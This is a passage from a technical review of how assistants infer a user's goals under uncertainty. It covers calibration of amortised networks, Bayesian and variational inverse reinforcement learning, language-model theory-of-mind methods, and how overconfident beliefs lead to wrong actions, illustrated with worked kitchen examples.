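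A network trained on limited simulations may not learn the exact posterior. Suppose just three of the simulated people fill the kettle from a bottle instead of the tap, and that this choice is unrelated to their goal. The exact posterior is still 0.59 for tea, 0.29 for coffee and 0.12 for soup. But there is a 23% chance that all three have the same goal, and a network that memorises its training data will then treat the bottle as proof of that goal. Delaunoy explains more generally that when data are scarce, many networks fit them equally well but can disagree widely about new cases. An assistant that uses only one of those networks ignores the disagreement.

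Unfamiliar behaviour causes a similar problem. Inverse planning can score even an odd sequence of actions, but a network has no planner to do this. If its training included nothing similar, it can give one goal a probability close to 1. This is approximation error if the simulator could have produced the behaviour but rarely did, but if the simulator could never have produced it, the model of the person is wrong as well.

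One safeguard is to use the network to generate candidate goals and a planner to evaluate them. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) does this for two agents, each trying to infer the other's goal, with 90 possible pairs of goals. It measured both accuracy and divergence from exact inference. Accuracy levelled off after about six particles, but the uncertainty estimates improved with more particles. A baseline network that predicted without planning had poor accuracy.

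Networks can also replace other parts of the calculation. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), a network replaces the formula for a person's best action, and on simulated data the resulting posteriors had nearly the same means and standard deviations as those from the formula. *Differentiable User Models* (2022) departs further from Bayes' rule. Its network maps behaviour to a distribution over an internal code that describes the user, and never approximates the posterior over the user's actual characteristics. Nobody can directly check whether that distribution is calibrated, because the code has no true value to compare it with.

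### Expected coverage

A trained network is fast enough to test on thousands of simulated people. The usual measure is expected coverage. For each simulated person, the tester takes the most probable goals until they add up to, say, 90%, and checks whether the true goal is in that set:

coverage = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ g_i ∈ S₉₀(a_i) ]

Here a_i is the behaviour of person i, g_i is their true goal, S₉₀ is the 90% set, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true. Coverage below 90% means the posteriors are overconfident at that level. In the kitchen example, the shortcut gave tea a probability of 0.97 after the kettle, so its 90% set contains only tea. That set contains the true goal 59% of the time.

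*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured coverage for seven methods that infer a simulator's hidden parameters from its output. Two were amortised networks. The other five start afresh for each observation, and three of those use networks too. The seven test problems included an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, and the collision of two black holes. The methods had between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations to learn from. The researchers tested the amortised networks on at least 5,000 new cases per setting and the other methods on 300, because each case required a fresh run of those methods.

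Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The study plots coverage for each problem and gives no overall rate, but overconfidence was generally worse with few simulations, and running many did not guarantee that a method would avoid it. The amortised networks tended to be more cautious than the rest. Several of the other methods run simulations in rounds, concentrating each round where the previous one found high probability. Hermans and colleagues suggest that this can reinforce an early mistake, since a method that wrongly rules out a region stops simulating there and so never produces the evidence that would correct it.

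A general measure of accuracy can fail to show that an approximate posterior is too narrow. In one experiment, a classifier trained to distinguish an approximate posterior from the exact one gave the same score to an approximation that was too narrow and one that was too wide.

Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage above that of the average single network. If four networks give tea a probability of 0.97 and the fifth gives it 0.02, the average is 0.78. Averaging helps only when the networks disagree, and some of the averaged posteriors were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the data, which should encourage disagreement, helped less reliably. The researchers suspect this is because each network then has fewer distinct examples to learn from.

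### Training for caution

Delaunoy's thesis develops a way to build caution into the training. It starts from a classifier d that sees a goal and some behaviour and estimates the probability that they belong together, as opposed to coming from two different simulated people. The best possible classifier's odds, d/(1 − d), equal P(a | g)/P(a), so multiplying them by the prior gives the posterior. A classifier is balanced if its average output on matched pairs and its average output on mismatched pairs add up to 1:

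E_matched[d] + E_mismatched[d] = 1

The exact posterior meets this condition. Suppose the kitchen shortcut assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to tea, coffee and soup after the kettle and is exact otherwise. When converted into a classifier, it scores only 0.88. Balanced training adds a penalty of λ times the squared difference between this score and 1, usually with λ = 100, so the shortcut's penalty would be about 1.4.

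On six test problems, the balanced version was cautious on average with any number of simulations, while the ordinary version was often overconfident with few. With few simulations, the balanced posteriors were also wider and gave the true value a lower log-probability on average, though the gap closed as simulations increased. The prior is balanced too, so enforcing balance too strongly moves the posterior back toward the prior. In one particle-physics problem with 1,024 simulations, the overconfidence disappeared at a λ of about 25, and with λ above roughly 1,000 the posterior was the same as the prior.

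A balanced classifier is provably less confident than the best one in a certain average sense, but this does not guarantee good coverage or make any single belief safe. When Delaunoy extended balancing to networks that output the posterior directly, it generally worked, except on the Two Moons problem, where every method stayed overconfident with or without balancing. The Two Moons posterior has two peaks, which is the case that matters most for an assistant choosing between different goals.

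Balancing also becomes hard to enforce when simulations are very scarce. The thesis addresses this by averaging over many networks consistent with the data, choosing the starting distribution over networks so that the average is calibrated before any training.

### Inferring what someone values

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer their reward function, which measures how much they value each situation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes ambiguity as a central difficulty, because many reward functions explain the same actions. Even a reward of zero everywhere explains them, since it makes every action equally good. The posterior over reward functions can therefore have several peaks, or long ridges of equally good explanations.

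Bayesian methods have mostly explored these posteriors with Markov chains, the same propose-and-accept approach that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used for goals. The share of time a chain spends near a reward function estimates that function's probability. If two peaks have masses of 0.8 and 0.2 and little between them, the chain may stay near whichever it reaches first. Suppose a chain in the smaller peak has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving at each step. After 1,000 steps, 90% of the chains that started there are still there, and each puts that peak's probability at 100% instead of 20%.

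Unlike a variational fit, the chain would correct itself if it ran long enough. But Sheng and colleagues note that some common chains can take exponential time to jump between peaks, and according to Hermans and colleagues, no test can prove that a chain has run long enough. To infer the goal of their simulated drone, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran many independent chains and kept only the last state of each. A stuck chain then contributes only one sample instead of the whole belief, although this doesn't help if all the chains get stuck in the same place.

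Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the chain with a variational fit, which copes with much larger problems. Their method, QVIRL, fits a joint bell curve to the values Q(s,a), where Q is now the total future reward from taking action a and then acting optimally, so higher is better. The rewards follow from the values:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

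Here s′ is the next situation, and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Working back from values to rewards reduces the need for planning, as in the 2024 method by Bajgar, Abate and colleagues. QVIRL also keeps the correlations between values, which a mean-field fit would discard. These correlations matter because a person's choices show only how the values of different actions compare.

QVIRL makes three approximations. The first is the single bell curve, which can't represent two separate peaks. The second is needed because the maximum of several uncertain values does not follow a bell curve. QVIRL takes the maximum two values at a time and replaces each result with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. A simpler version uses the action with the highest mean. If two actions have independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the better one is worth 0.56 on average,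 but the simpler version counts it as 0. In a small grid world, that version was accurate in most squares but overestimated the reward in two where the best next action was unclear. The third approximation is a formula for the average probability of each action given the uncertain values. It agreed fairly well with estimates from 10,000 samples, though less so when the values of the two actions were less correlated.

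The main test used 100 random grid worlds, with five short demonstrations from a simulated expert in each. It measured how often the 90% interval for a square's reward contained the true reward.

| Method | Intervals containing the true reward |
|---|---|
| ValueWalk, the 2024 Markov chain method | 88.8% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% |
| AVRIL, an earlier variational method | 52.1% |

AVRIL is badly overconfident because it ties the rewards to a single best guess of the values, so its posterior leaves out most of the uncertainty about which behaviour is best. In a nine-square example, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five squares where the Markov chain gave between 40 and 64. The result also depended on a setting that controls how tightly AVRIL links rewards to values. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty in eight of the nine squares, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially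 returned the prior. The main test used the setting that brought AVRIL closest to the Markov chain on separate grids, so the 52% is, if anything, generous to AVRIL.

QVIRL's good result is weaker evidence of how well it handles posteriors with several peaks. The prior was a bell curve, and Bajgar and colleagues report that the posterior stayed reasonably close to that shape, so the experiment hardly tested the method's main assumption.

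None of these studies measured calibration over the goals of real people. Hermans and colleagues, like Delaunoy, inferred the settings of simulators, mostly scientific ones, and the grid-world experts were programs that chose actions exactly as QVIRL assumed. That match makes the grid worlds a clean test of approximation error. All three methods saw the same demonstrations, and the Markov chain's 88.8% shows that AVRIL's false certainty about what the expert valued was not an inevitable result of that evidence.

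## Language models that infer what a user wants

Inverse planning requires a planner that can pursue each goal, and training a network requires a simulator to supply examples. Nobody has built either for most of what people ask of an assistant. A language model can infer goals without them because it can name goals and evaluate behaviour in ordinary words.

A language model can do up to three jobs: propose goals the person might have, score how well each goal explains what the person did, and state the final belief. If it proposes the goals, it may never name the true one. If it scores them, it replaces the planner, and a misjudgment that favours the same goal at every step adds up, as it did when the search missed the key. If it states the final belief directly, that belief can contain both errors plus bad arithmetic, and it comes without a prior or likelihoods to check.

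Language models also make it harder to distinguish approximation error from model misspecification. If a planner could have computed the likelihood, the language model's score approximates it, and any difference between the two is approximation error. If no planner exists, the scores themselves are the model of the person, so poor scores are misspecification.

### AutoToM

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use a language model to propose and to score, and leave the final belief to Bayes' rule. Given a story and a question about someone's mind, their system first decides which hidden variables matter, such as the person's goal or what they believe about their surroundings. GPT-4o then suggests a few values for each variable and estimates how probable each link between them is. To infer a goal g from an action a in situation s, for example, the system can sum over the person's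 possible beliefs b:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(g) Σ_b P(b | s) P(a | b, g)

Before summing, the system drops values that make one of the links very improbable. This saves computation and hardly affected accuracy in tests, but it can remove a possibility too early. Suppose the coffee jar is empty and the person has probably noticed. The system might drop the possibility that they haven't noticed, which is the best explanation if they then reach for the jar.

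The system also chooses its own model of the person. It starts with a few hidden variables, adds others, and brings in earlier events if necessary. It scores each model by

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

where H is the entropy of the answer. In one story, a barista pours oat milk into a jug, and a colleague secretly swaps it for almond milk. The first model gave a probability of 0.5 to each milk when asked which one the barista believed was in the jug. An expanded model gave oat milk, the correct answer, 0.9.

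In that story, the extra variables were relevant. But a more certain model scores higher whether or not its certainty is justified. Suppose two goals are equally likely, the evidence favours neither, and the log-odds from each candidate model have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single model gives one goal a probability above 90% in about 3% of cases, while the most confident of five models does so in 13%.

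The selection improved accuracy. Across five theory-of-mind benchmarks, the system answered 82.4% of questions correctly, compared with 77.5% when it kept the first set of variables and 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. On questions about goals in MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for things at home, the system scored 69% and GPT-4o scored 32%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the system's probabilities with human judgments in two classic studies, including the maze experiment by Baker and colleagues. For goals in the maze, the correlation was 0.93, while o3-mini, a reasoning model that stated its confidence directly, reached 0.97. On the harder questions about desires and beliefs, the system's correlations were 0.88 and 0.73, and o3-mini's were 0.52 and 0.03. A high correlation does not establish calibration. Confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 correlate perfectly with confidences of 0.55,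 0.60 and 0.65, but at most one set can be calibrated for the same three beliefs.

In a final test, a simulated helper watched another agent do housework, inferred its goal and joined in. The system, which tracked candidate goals with a particle filter, made the work 27.7% faster over 20 episodes. The work was 6.8% faster when the helper used GPT-4o's guesses and 6.3% faster when it used randomly chosen goals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate uncertainty estimates, but the test measured only speed, so picking the right goal more often could explain the gain equally well.

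### Thought-tracing

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces thought-tracing, a particle filter whose particles are sentences. The method splits a story into steps and works out what a person in it perceived at each one. A language model then writes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking and revises each as the story continues.

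Whenever the person acts, the language model rates how likely the action was under each hypothesis, on a six-option scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The method turns these ratings into weights and resamples if the effective sample size (ESS) is low. If the hypotheses have become too similar in wording, it paraphrases them. The language model then writes a short summary of the weighted hypotheses for each step, and whichever model answers the questions reads these summaries.

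Four particles are very few. Suppose one hypothesis gets the top rating (0.9) and the other three get the bottom rating (0.1). The weights are then 0.75 for the leader and 0.083 for each of the others, and the effective sample size (ESS) is 1.7. If the method resamples, each of the other hypotheses disappears in 71% of runs, and only the leader survives in 32% of runs. Paraphrasing can't bring back a lost goal because it changes only the wording.

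Kim and colleagues tested four language models on 200 questions from MMToM-QA, about half on beliefs and half on goals. The models did poorly on the goal questions.

| Model | Belief questions, alone | Belief questions, with tracing | Goal questions, alone | Goal questions, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 78.4% | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% | 59.8% | 42.9% | 27.6% |
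| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6% | 75.5% | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.0% | 60.8% | 32.7% | 29.6% |

Tracing improved every model's score on beliefs but lowered it on goals, although for GPT-4o and Qwen the drop was two or three questions. When the models also reasoned step by step before answering, three of the four did better on goals than without either method. But GPT-4o scored 42.9% with both methods and 56.1% with step-by-step reasoning alone.

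Kim and colleagues read through the models' errors and found a shared bias. When someone searching a flat kept coming across the same object and leaving it alone, the models tended to guess that the person was looking for that object, although common sense suggests the person wanted something else.

Weighting the hypotheses contributed less than one might expect from the particle-filter design. Giving them all equal weight lowered scores by 0 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a benchmark about false beliefs, equal weighting lowered scores by 2 to 4 points, while leaving out the step that infers what the person perceived lowered them by 13 to 20.

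### Hypotheses that overlap and likelihoods in words

A language model may propose the same goal several times in different words. Suppose it proposes "wants tea", "wants a cup of tea", "is making a brew" and "wants coffee", and gives each the same starting weight. After the person fills the kettle, the three tea hypotheses together have 78% of the weight. With one hypothesis for each drink, tea would have 55%, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the repetition.

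Open-Ended SIPS, the Block Words system, avoids this by dividing each weight by the probability of proposing that goal. Thought-tracing omits this correction because most commercial language models don't provide the necessary probabilities.

The omission can also cause the method to count the latest action twice, because the language model sees that action before writing its hypotheses and the method then uses it to weight them. In the kitchen, the exact posterior after the kettle and the tea tin was 0.96 for tea. If the language model proposed drinks with exactly those probabilities, weighting them by the tin again would raise tea to 0.998. The implied chance of being wrong would fall from the correct value of about one in 27 to one in 460.

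Reading likelihoods from a verbal scale adds rounding errors. Suppose an action has a probability of 59% under one goal and 61% under another, and the nearest options on the scale stand for 50% and 70%. Rounding raises the likelihood ratio in favour of the second goal from 1.03 to 1.4. If the two goals start out equally likely and the assistant counts ten such actions as separate evidence, it gives the second goal a probability of 97% instead of 58%.

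A scale with a floor can also make an assistant slow to revise its beliefs. When the person took out the coffee grinder, exact inference raised the probability that they wanted coffee to 0.71, because the probability of a person who wants tea doing this is only 0.01. If the lowest rating counts as 0.05, the probability of coffee rises only to 0.33, and the assistant still favours tea. Even so, Kim and colleagues found that the verbal scale worked better and more consistently than probabilities taken directly from the language model.

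Inference can also go wrong when a language model rates how plausible an action is instead of how probable it is. One AutoToM prompt has the model judge whether an action is likely or unlikely given a goal and a belief, and count anything possible as likely. This favours vague goals. Suppose a person could take four actions, and "wants something from the kitchen" gives each a score of 0.9, while "wants tea" gives filling the kettle 0.9 and the other three 0.1 each. Filling the kettle then scores the same under both goals. But the probabilities of the possible actions must sum to one, so filling the kettle should get 0.25 under the vague goal and 0.75 under "wants tea". An assistant that uses the raw scores misses this threefold evidence for tea.

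### Bayes' rule or the language model's own arithmetic

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes LAIP, a method that uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible action is under each hypothesis. LAIP rescales these estimates to sum to one, then applies Bayes' rule.

One test of LAIP involved a person choosing between Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants. In one version, the person walks past the Chinese restaurant to a room where they can see that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The sensible reading is that they like Japanese food best and Chinese second. LAIP gave this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48%. GPT-4o gave it 1% when asked directly for its beliefs. Two popular methods that make a language model reason or reflect in several rounds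 gave it 4% and 0.3%, and made the model more confident that the person preferred Chinese food.

A second experiment isolated the calculation of the posterior. Seven language models supplied likelihoods for ten walks. In one condition, a program computed the posterior. In another, the language model received the prior and the table of likelihoods and had to compute the posterior itself. Gelpí and colleagues compared both conditions with an ideal observer that used no language model.

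The results correlated significantly with the ideal observer's for all seven models when the program did the calculation, but only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the larger of two Llama 3 models when the language models did it themselves. For GPT-4o, it made no difference whether the program or the model did the calculation. The program's advantage tended to be larger for smaller models, although it was statistically significant only for Mixtral and Gemma 2. With only five runs per walk in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

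A capable language model can apply Bayes' rule to numbers it has been given, but it is much less reliable when it has to go straight from behaviour to a belief. When asked for a posterior without being led through the likelihoods, none of the models produced results that correlated significantly with the ideal observer's, with or without step-by-step reasoning. On one type of goal question in MMToM-QA, where the person has just learned something new, GPT-4 was right only 2.7% of the time, far below chance, while LAIP with GPT-4 was right 80% of the time.

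Another example from the same paper is closer to everyday assistance. Carol is planning a birthday dinner for her colleague Alice and has watched her choose four meals. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but she ate something else at three of the meals because she was ill or had few options. GPT-4o, asked directly, gave a combined probability of 62% to hypotheses about plain or comfort food and 5% to the two correct ones. LAIP gave the correct ones 37% because it accounted for how likely each choice was in the circumstances. This is a single invented scenario, but an assistant could easily make the same mistake with a user's order history.

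### Holding on to an early reading

In conversation, most of the evidence about what someone wants comes from what they say. Suppose a user asks for help polishing a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant assigns probability 0.7 to a board meeting and 0.3 to an engineering post-mortem. The user then adds that the memo has to cover why a launch failed, a request that is a hundred times more likely if they meant the post-mortem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the post-mortem rises to 0.98. If the assistant had started with probability 1 on the board meeting and 0 on the post-mortem, the same request would have left both unchanged.

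Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) open *Clarification Is Not Correction* with the memo example. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks in which the first request was ambiguous and a later message settled what the user meant. The main set had 290 generated tasks, and the whole study included 7,160 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers. One experiment gave the models equivalent information in different orders.

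| Model | Success, everything at once | Success, clear information first | Success, ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

With exact inference, the order of the information wouldn't matter, because multiplying the same likelihoods in any order gives the same result. But the two models scored 7 and 10 percentage points lower when the ambiguous request came before the clear information than when it came after. Order explains only part of the failures, since both models also failed often when they were given everything at once.

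Lin and colleagues also scored contamination, meaning how much of the model's earlier interpretation remained in the final answer. It averaged 0.13 for writing, 0.14 for planning and 0.26 for code, where an early assumption can shape the program's whole structure. The models often acknowledged a correction without acting on it. In coding tasks, they acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and changed their behaviour in 86.4% of cases.

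Summaries make early commitment more likely. Assistants often compress a long conversation into notes, and 62.5% of the summaries in one test presented an open question as settled. An assistant that reads only such a summary cannot tell that the question was open.

Lin and colleagues call this "early posterior collapse" by analogy. They inferred it from traces of the old reading in the text and didn't measure any probabilities inside the models. They accept that the models might instead be sensitive to word order or position, or be bad at following instructions. They also mention a bias towards recent text, although that alone would probably help when the clarification comes last. In a small follow-up, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and cut measured contamination from 0.10 to zero. This fits the idea of a lingering assumption,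 but a clearer instruction might have helped for other reasons.

### Losing track when the user's goal changes

A user can also change what they want, and an assistant that keeps its old belief is then wrong even if that belief was once correct. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) converts existing test problems into conversations of up to seven turns. The simulated user adds details twice, revises details twice, and switches twice from a related task to the real one. By the last turn, the user's request matches the original problem exactly, so the original scoring still applies.

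They tested nine models on 200 maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 web-search questions and 50 programming tasks. Nearly all scores fell. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy on the first two sets.

| Type of conversation | Maths problems | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| User adds details | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| User revises details | 97.0% | 77.0% |
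| User switches task | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% |

Three models fell to zero on the programming tasks, but this is weak evidence about their beliefs, because at least one of them, GPT 5.1, was using up its allowance of tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 didn't fall.

GPT 5.5's performance dropped little when the user explicitly replaced one detail with another. The apparent conflict with *Clarification Is Not Correction* may come from differences between the studies. In the memo example, the assistant supplied the wrong reading itself, while here the user stated the old detail and then withdrew it. The studies also used different models.

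Some of the errors came from losing track of the user's goal. Tack and colleagues stopped GPT 5.1 after each turn of the maths conversations and asked what the user currently wanted. It scored between 96% and 99% when the user had only added or revised details, but 89% after one change of task and 82% after two. The model had to give a single answer without a probability, so the test can't show how confident it was when it was wrong.

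Other errors remained even when the model was told the goal. On database queries where the user switched task, GPT 5.5 improved from 65% to 75% when each message restated everything the user currently wanted. The remaining gap to 80% can't come from a wrong belief about the goal. Tack and colleagues suspect that the earlier conversation distracts the model, so a wrong answer late in a conversation is weak evidence of a wrong belief.

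### Keeping several hypotheses alive

The average contamination score rose from 0.18 to 1.03 when Lin and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, having the language model write down several readings and keep them all in view. As the number of readings went from one to five, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 5% to 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 23% to 5%. A list of readings has no weights, so nothing in it reduces the influence of a reading the user has ruled out.

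Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, keep weighted hypotheses as vectors of numbers inside the agent instead of as text. Their hypotheses concern the state of the world and not anyone's goals. For example, an agent looking for a laptop may have ruled out the dresser but not the bed, the drawer or the shelf. One shared vector stores what the agent has established, and each hypothesis has its own vector for what remains open. The belief about a set of facts y is a weighted mixture of K hypotheses:

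P(y) = Σ_i w_i Π_q P(y_q | shared vector, vector i)

The facts are independent within each hypothesis, but the mixture can still represent correlations between them. In the kitchen example, one hypothesis could be tea with milk and another coffee without milk. The mean-field approximation couldn't represent this correlation between the drink and the milk.

After each action, LAMB checks how well each hypothesis predicted the result, compared with the average of the others. It uses this comparison to revise the hypotheses, and a trained function then recalculates their weights. The weights don't come from Bayes' rule, so their calibration depends entirely on the training. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives each hypothesis separately, since an average of "on the bed" and "in the drawer" would describe neither place.

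On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% for a similar agent that kept its belief as text. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the figures were 83.5% and 61.5%. The two agents tied on a third benchmark, BabyAI. These gains suggest that how an agent stores its hypotheses matters, but success rates don't show whether the weights it gives them are calibrated.

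Applying the method to users would be harder. Ding and colleagues trained the hypotheses on facts from the simulator, which always records the laptop's location. Training them on people's goals would require a record of what each person wanted, even if they never stated it.

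## From a wrong belief to a wrong action

Suppose the assistant in the kitchen can make tea, make coffee or ask which one the user wants. The right drink has a loss of 0, the wrong drink has a loss of 10, and asking has a loss of 1. The evidence supports a 70% probability of tea and 30% of coffee. Making tea has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the assistant should ask.

Suppose a particle filter has lost most of its coffee particles and assigns 99% probability to tea. The assistant calculates an expected loss of 0.1 for making tea, so it makes tea without asking. The true average loss is still 3. The person avoids a question in seven cases out of ten and gets the wrong drink in the other three.

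With these penalties, the assistant should ask whenever its probability for the leading goal is below 90%, which is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for wrong help. An error matters only if it moves the belief across that threshold. Reporting 85% instead of 70% makes no difference, because the assistant asks either way. A larger penalty for wrong help raises the threshold. If it were 200, the threshold would be 99.5%, and the assistant would ask even at a reported 99%. But if every particle has tea as its goal, the assistant reports exactly 100% and won't ask, however large the penalty for wrong help.

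### Five ways to act on a belief

Many assistants use simpler rules than weighing the consequences of each action. The simplest is to act on the most likely goal as if it were certain. An assistant that follows this rule makes tea whether it is 70% or 99% confident that the user wants tea, so overstated confidence does no extra harm unless it also changes which goal seems most likely.

A more careful assistant acts only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) calls this approach "predict-then-act". In the paper's feeding experiment, a person used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bite of food. A threshold method helped only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start. An overconfident belief would pass the threshold sooner, so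 the robot would start helping earlier but would more often move towards the wrong bite.

Blending gives the robot a share of control that grows with its confidence. Suppose the tea is to the left of a robot arm and the coffee is to the right. The person wants coffee and steers right at full speed, but the robot wrongly infers that they want tea and steers left at full speed. If the robot's share equals the probability of tea minus the probability of coffee, a 70:30 belief in favor of tea gives it a share of 0.4, and the arm still moves right at a fifth of full speed. A 99:1 belief gives it a share of 0.98, and the arm moves left at 96% of full speed.

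An assistant that minimises expected cost compares all its options, as in the ask-or-act example, and can also find actions that help with several goals, such as fetching a mug. In the feeding task, the robot turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all the bites before it knew which one the person wanted. Users said this early help was the most useful, and they reached their goals faster and with less joystick input than with a predict-then-act method. They also preferred the expected-cost robot for feeding, but their preference was not significant for a simpler grasping task.

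An assistant that plans over its future beliefs also counts the value of what it may learn. Suppose waiting for the person's next action carries a penalty of 0.2, and that action will point to the drink they want with probability 0.9. If the assistant holds the true belief of 70% in tea, an action pointing to tea raises that belief to 95%, and the assistant makes tea. An action pointing to coffee raises the belief in coffee to only 79%, and the assistant asks. The average penalty is 0.84, slightly better than asking straight away. If the reported belief in tea is 99%, an action pointing to coffee would still leave it at 92%, above the threshold for acting. Nothing the person might do next would change the decision, so the assistant assigns no value to waiting.

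| Rule | At a reported 70% | At a reported 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely goal | Makes tea | Makes tea |
| Threshold of 90% | Holds back | Makes tea |
| Blending | Takes 40% of the control | Takes 98% of the control |
| Expected cost, without waiting | Asks | Makes tea |
| Planning ahead | Waits for the next action | Makes tea |

The wrong belief increases the loss most for planning ahead, the most sophisticated rule, from 0.84 to 3. Acting for the most likely goal gives a loss of 3 with either belief.

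### QMDP and the missing value of questions

Planning over every possible future belief is usually infeasible, so many assistants use an approximation called QMDP, also known as hindsight optimisation. It scores each action by

Q(b, a) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(s, a)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(s,a) is the cost of taking action a now and then doing whatever is best for g. To do what is best for g, the assistant would have to know that g is the goal. QMDP therefore assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step, whatever the assistant does.

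In the kitchen, QMDP scores making tea at 3 and asking at 1, as before. But it scores waiting at 0.2, because it assumes the assistant will know the goal at the next step anyway. Asking gets no credit for the information it brings, so it always loses to waiting, which has a smaller penalty. The assistant waits, and if the person does nothing informative, it waits again. Javdani and colleagues chose QMDP partly because it works well when information is easy to get, as it is when someone is steering a joystick. It also never opposes the user just to learn more. At a reported probability of 99%, making tea scores 0.1 and beats waiting, so the assistant acts without even the information it could have gained by waiting.

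*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses QMDP in an assistant called CLIPS, which builds on the particle filter SIPS. CLIPS observes a person's actions and instructions. It assumes the person has a joint plan in mind for both of them, and uses a language model to score how probable an instruction would be under each plan. If someone heading for a locked door asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, CLIPS can infer which one they need.

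The main test used 30 problems in a two-player version of the maze game Doors, Keys & Gems, in which any of four gems could be the goal. "Correct help" in the table is the share of the chosen keys and doors that belonged to the best plan consistent with the instruction.

| Method | Probability of true goal | Correct help | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
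| Instruction only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | not measured |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | not measured |

In 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the instruction alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

An assistant could help well without being certain of the user's goal. The version that used only the instruction gave the true gem a probability of little more than half, yet nine in ten of its choices were correct. In some problems the evidence could not settle the goal, and CLIPS then looked for help that suited several goals. When asked to unlock "the red door" where there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to both the blue and the green gem. An assistant falsely certain of one gem would have had no reason to prefer that door.

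CLIPS can sample goals, but Tan and colleagues had it go through all of them "to avoid variance from sampling". Four independent random draws from four equally likely gems would miss the true one 32% of the time. Even with every goal included, the posterior is exact only relative to the estimated plan costs, which come from a limited search, so planning errors can still affect it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that listing every goal will become infeasible in larger problems. Their good results therefore show how well the action rule works without sampling error. They also fixed the belief before the assistant started helping, so the tests don't show whether the assistant would recover from a wrong initial belief.

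They also name the lack of information-gathering as a limitation: people ask questions when they are confused, and CLIPS doesn't.

### When an assistant's own actions become evidence

Once an assistant starts helping, its actions become part of the history from which it infers the goal, which can create a feedback loop. CLIPS models the person as planning for both of them, so the model predicts the assistant's actions as well as the person's. Updating on both sets of actions is an obvious but wrong way to use this model.

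Suppose an assistant's belief that the person wants tea is 70%, and it fetches a teapot. It would do this with probability 0.9 under the joint plan for tea and 0.1 under the plan for coffee. If it counts its own action as evidence, its belief in tea rises to 95%. If it then fetches the milk jug, and the same probabilities apply, the belief reaches 99.5%, even though the person has done nothing in the meantime. Tan and colleagues point out that an assistant might also mistakenly infer from its own inaction that the person's goal is one that needs no help.

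Their correction treats the assistant's actions as interventions. The assistant chose them on the basis of its own belief, so they carry no information about the person's goal. In the notation of causal inference, the assistant computes

P(g, π | states, words, human actions, do(assistant actions))

where π is the joint plan. In practice, it multiplies each hypothesis by the probability of the human's action alone and leaves out the probability of its own. The states still record what the assistant changed, so it can interpret the person's next move in that light. Without the correction, the error would count as misspecification, because the assistant would be treating its actions as if they came from the person's plan. But an approximation error could easily set off the loop by tipping the assistant towards the teapot in the first place.

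The correction doesn't cover people who change their minds because of the help. Suppose a robot assistant brings tea, and half of those who wanted coffee accept it to avoid a fuss, but the assistant assumes that only a tenth would. If it starts with a 70% belief that a person wants tea, it becomes 96% confident once they accept the cup, when the correct figure is 82%. Over 100 mornings, 85 people accept the tea, although only 70 wanted it. Anyone who checks the assistant's beliefs against the cups people accepted will overestimate how often it was right.

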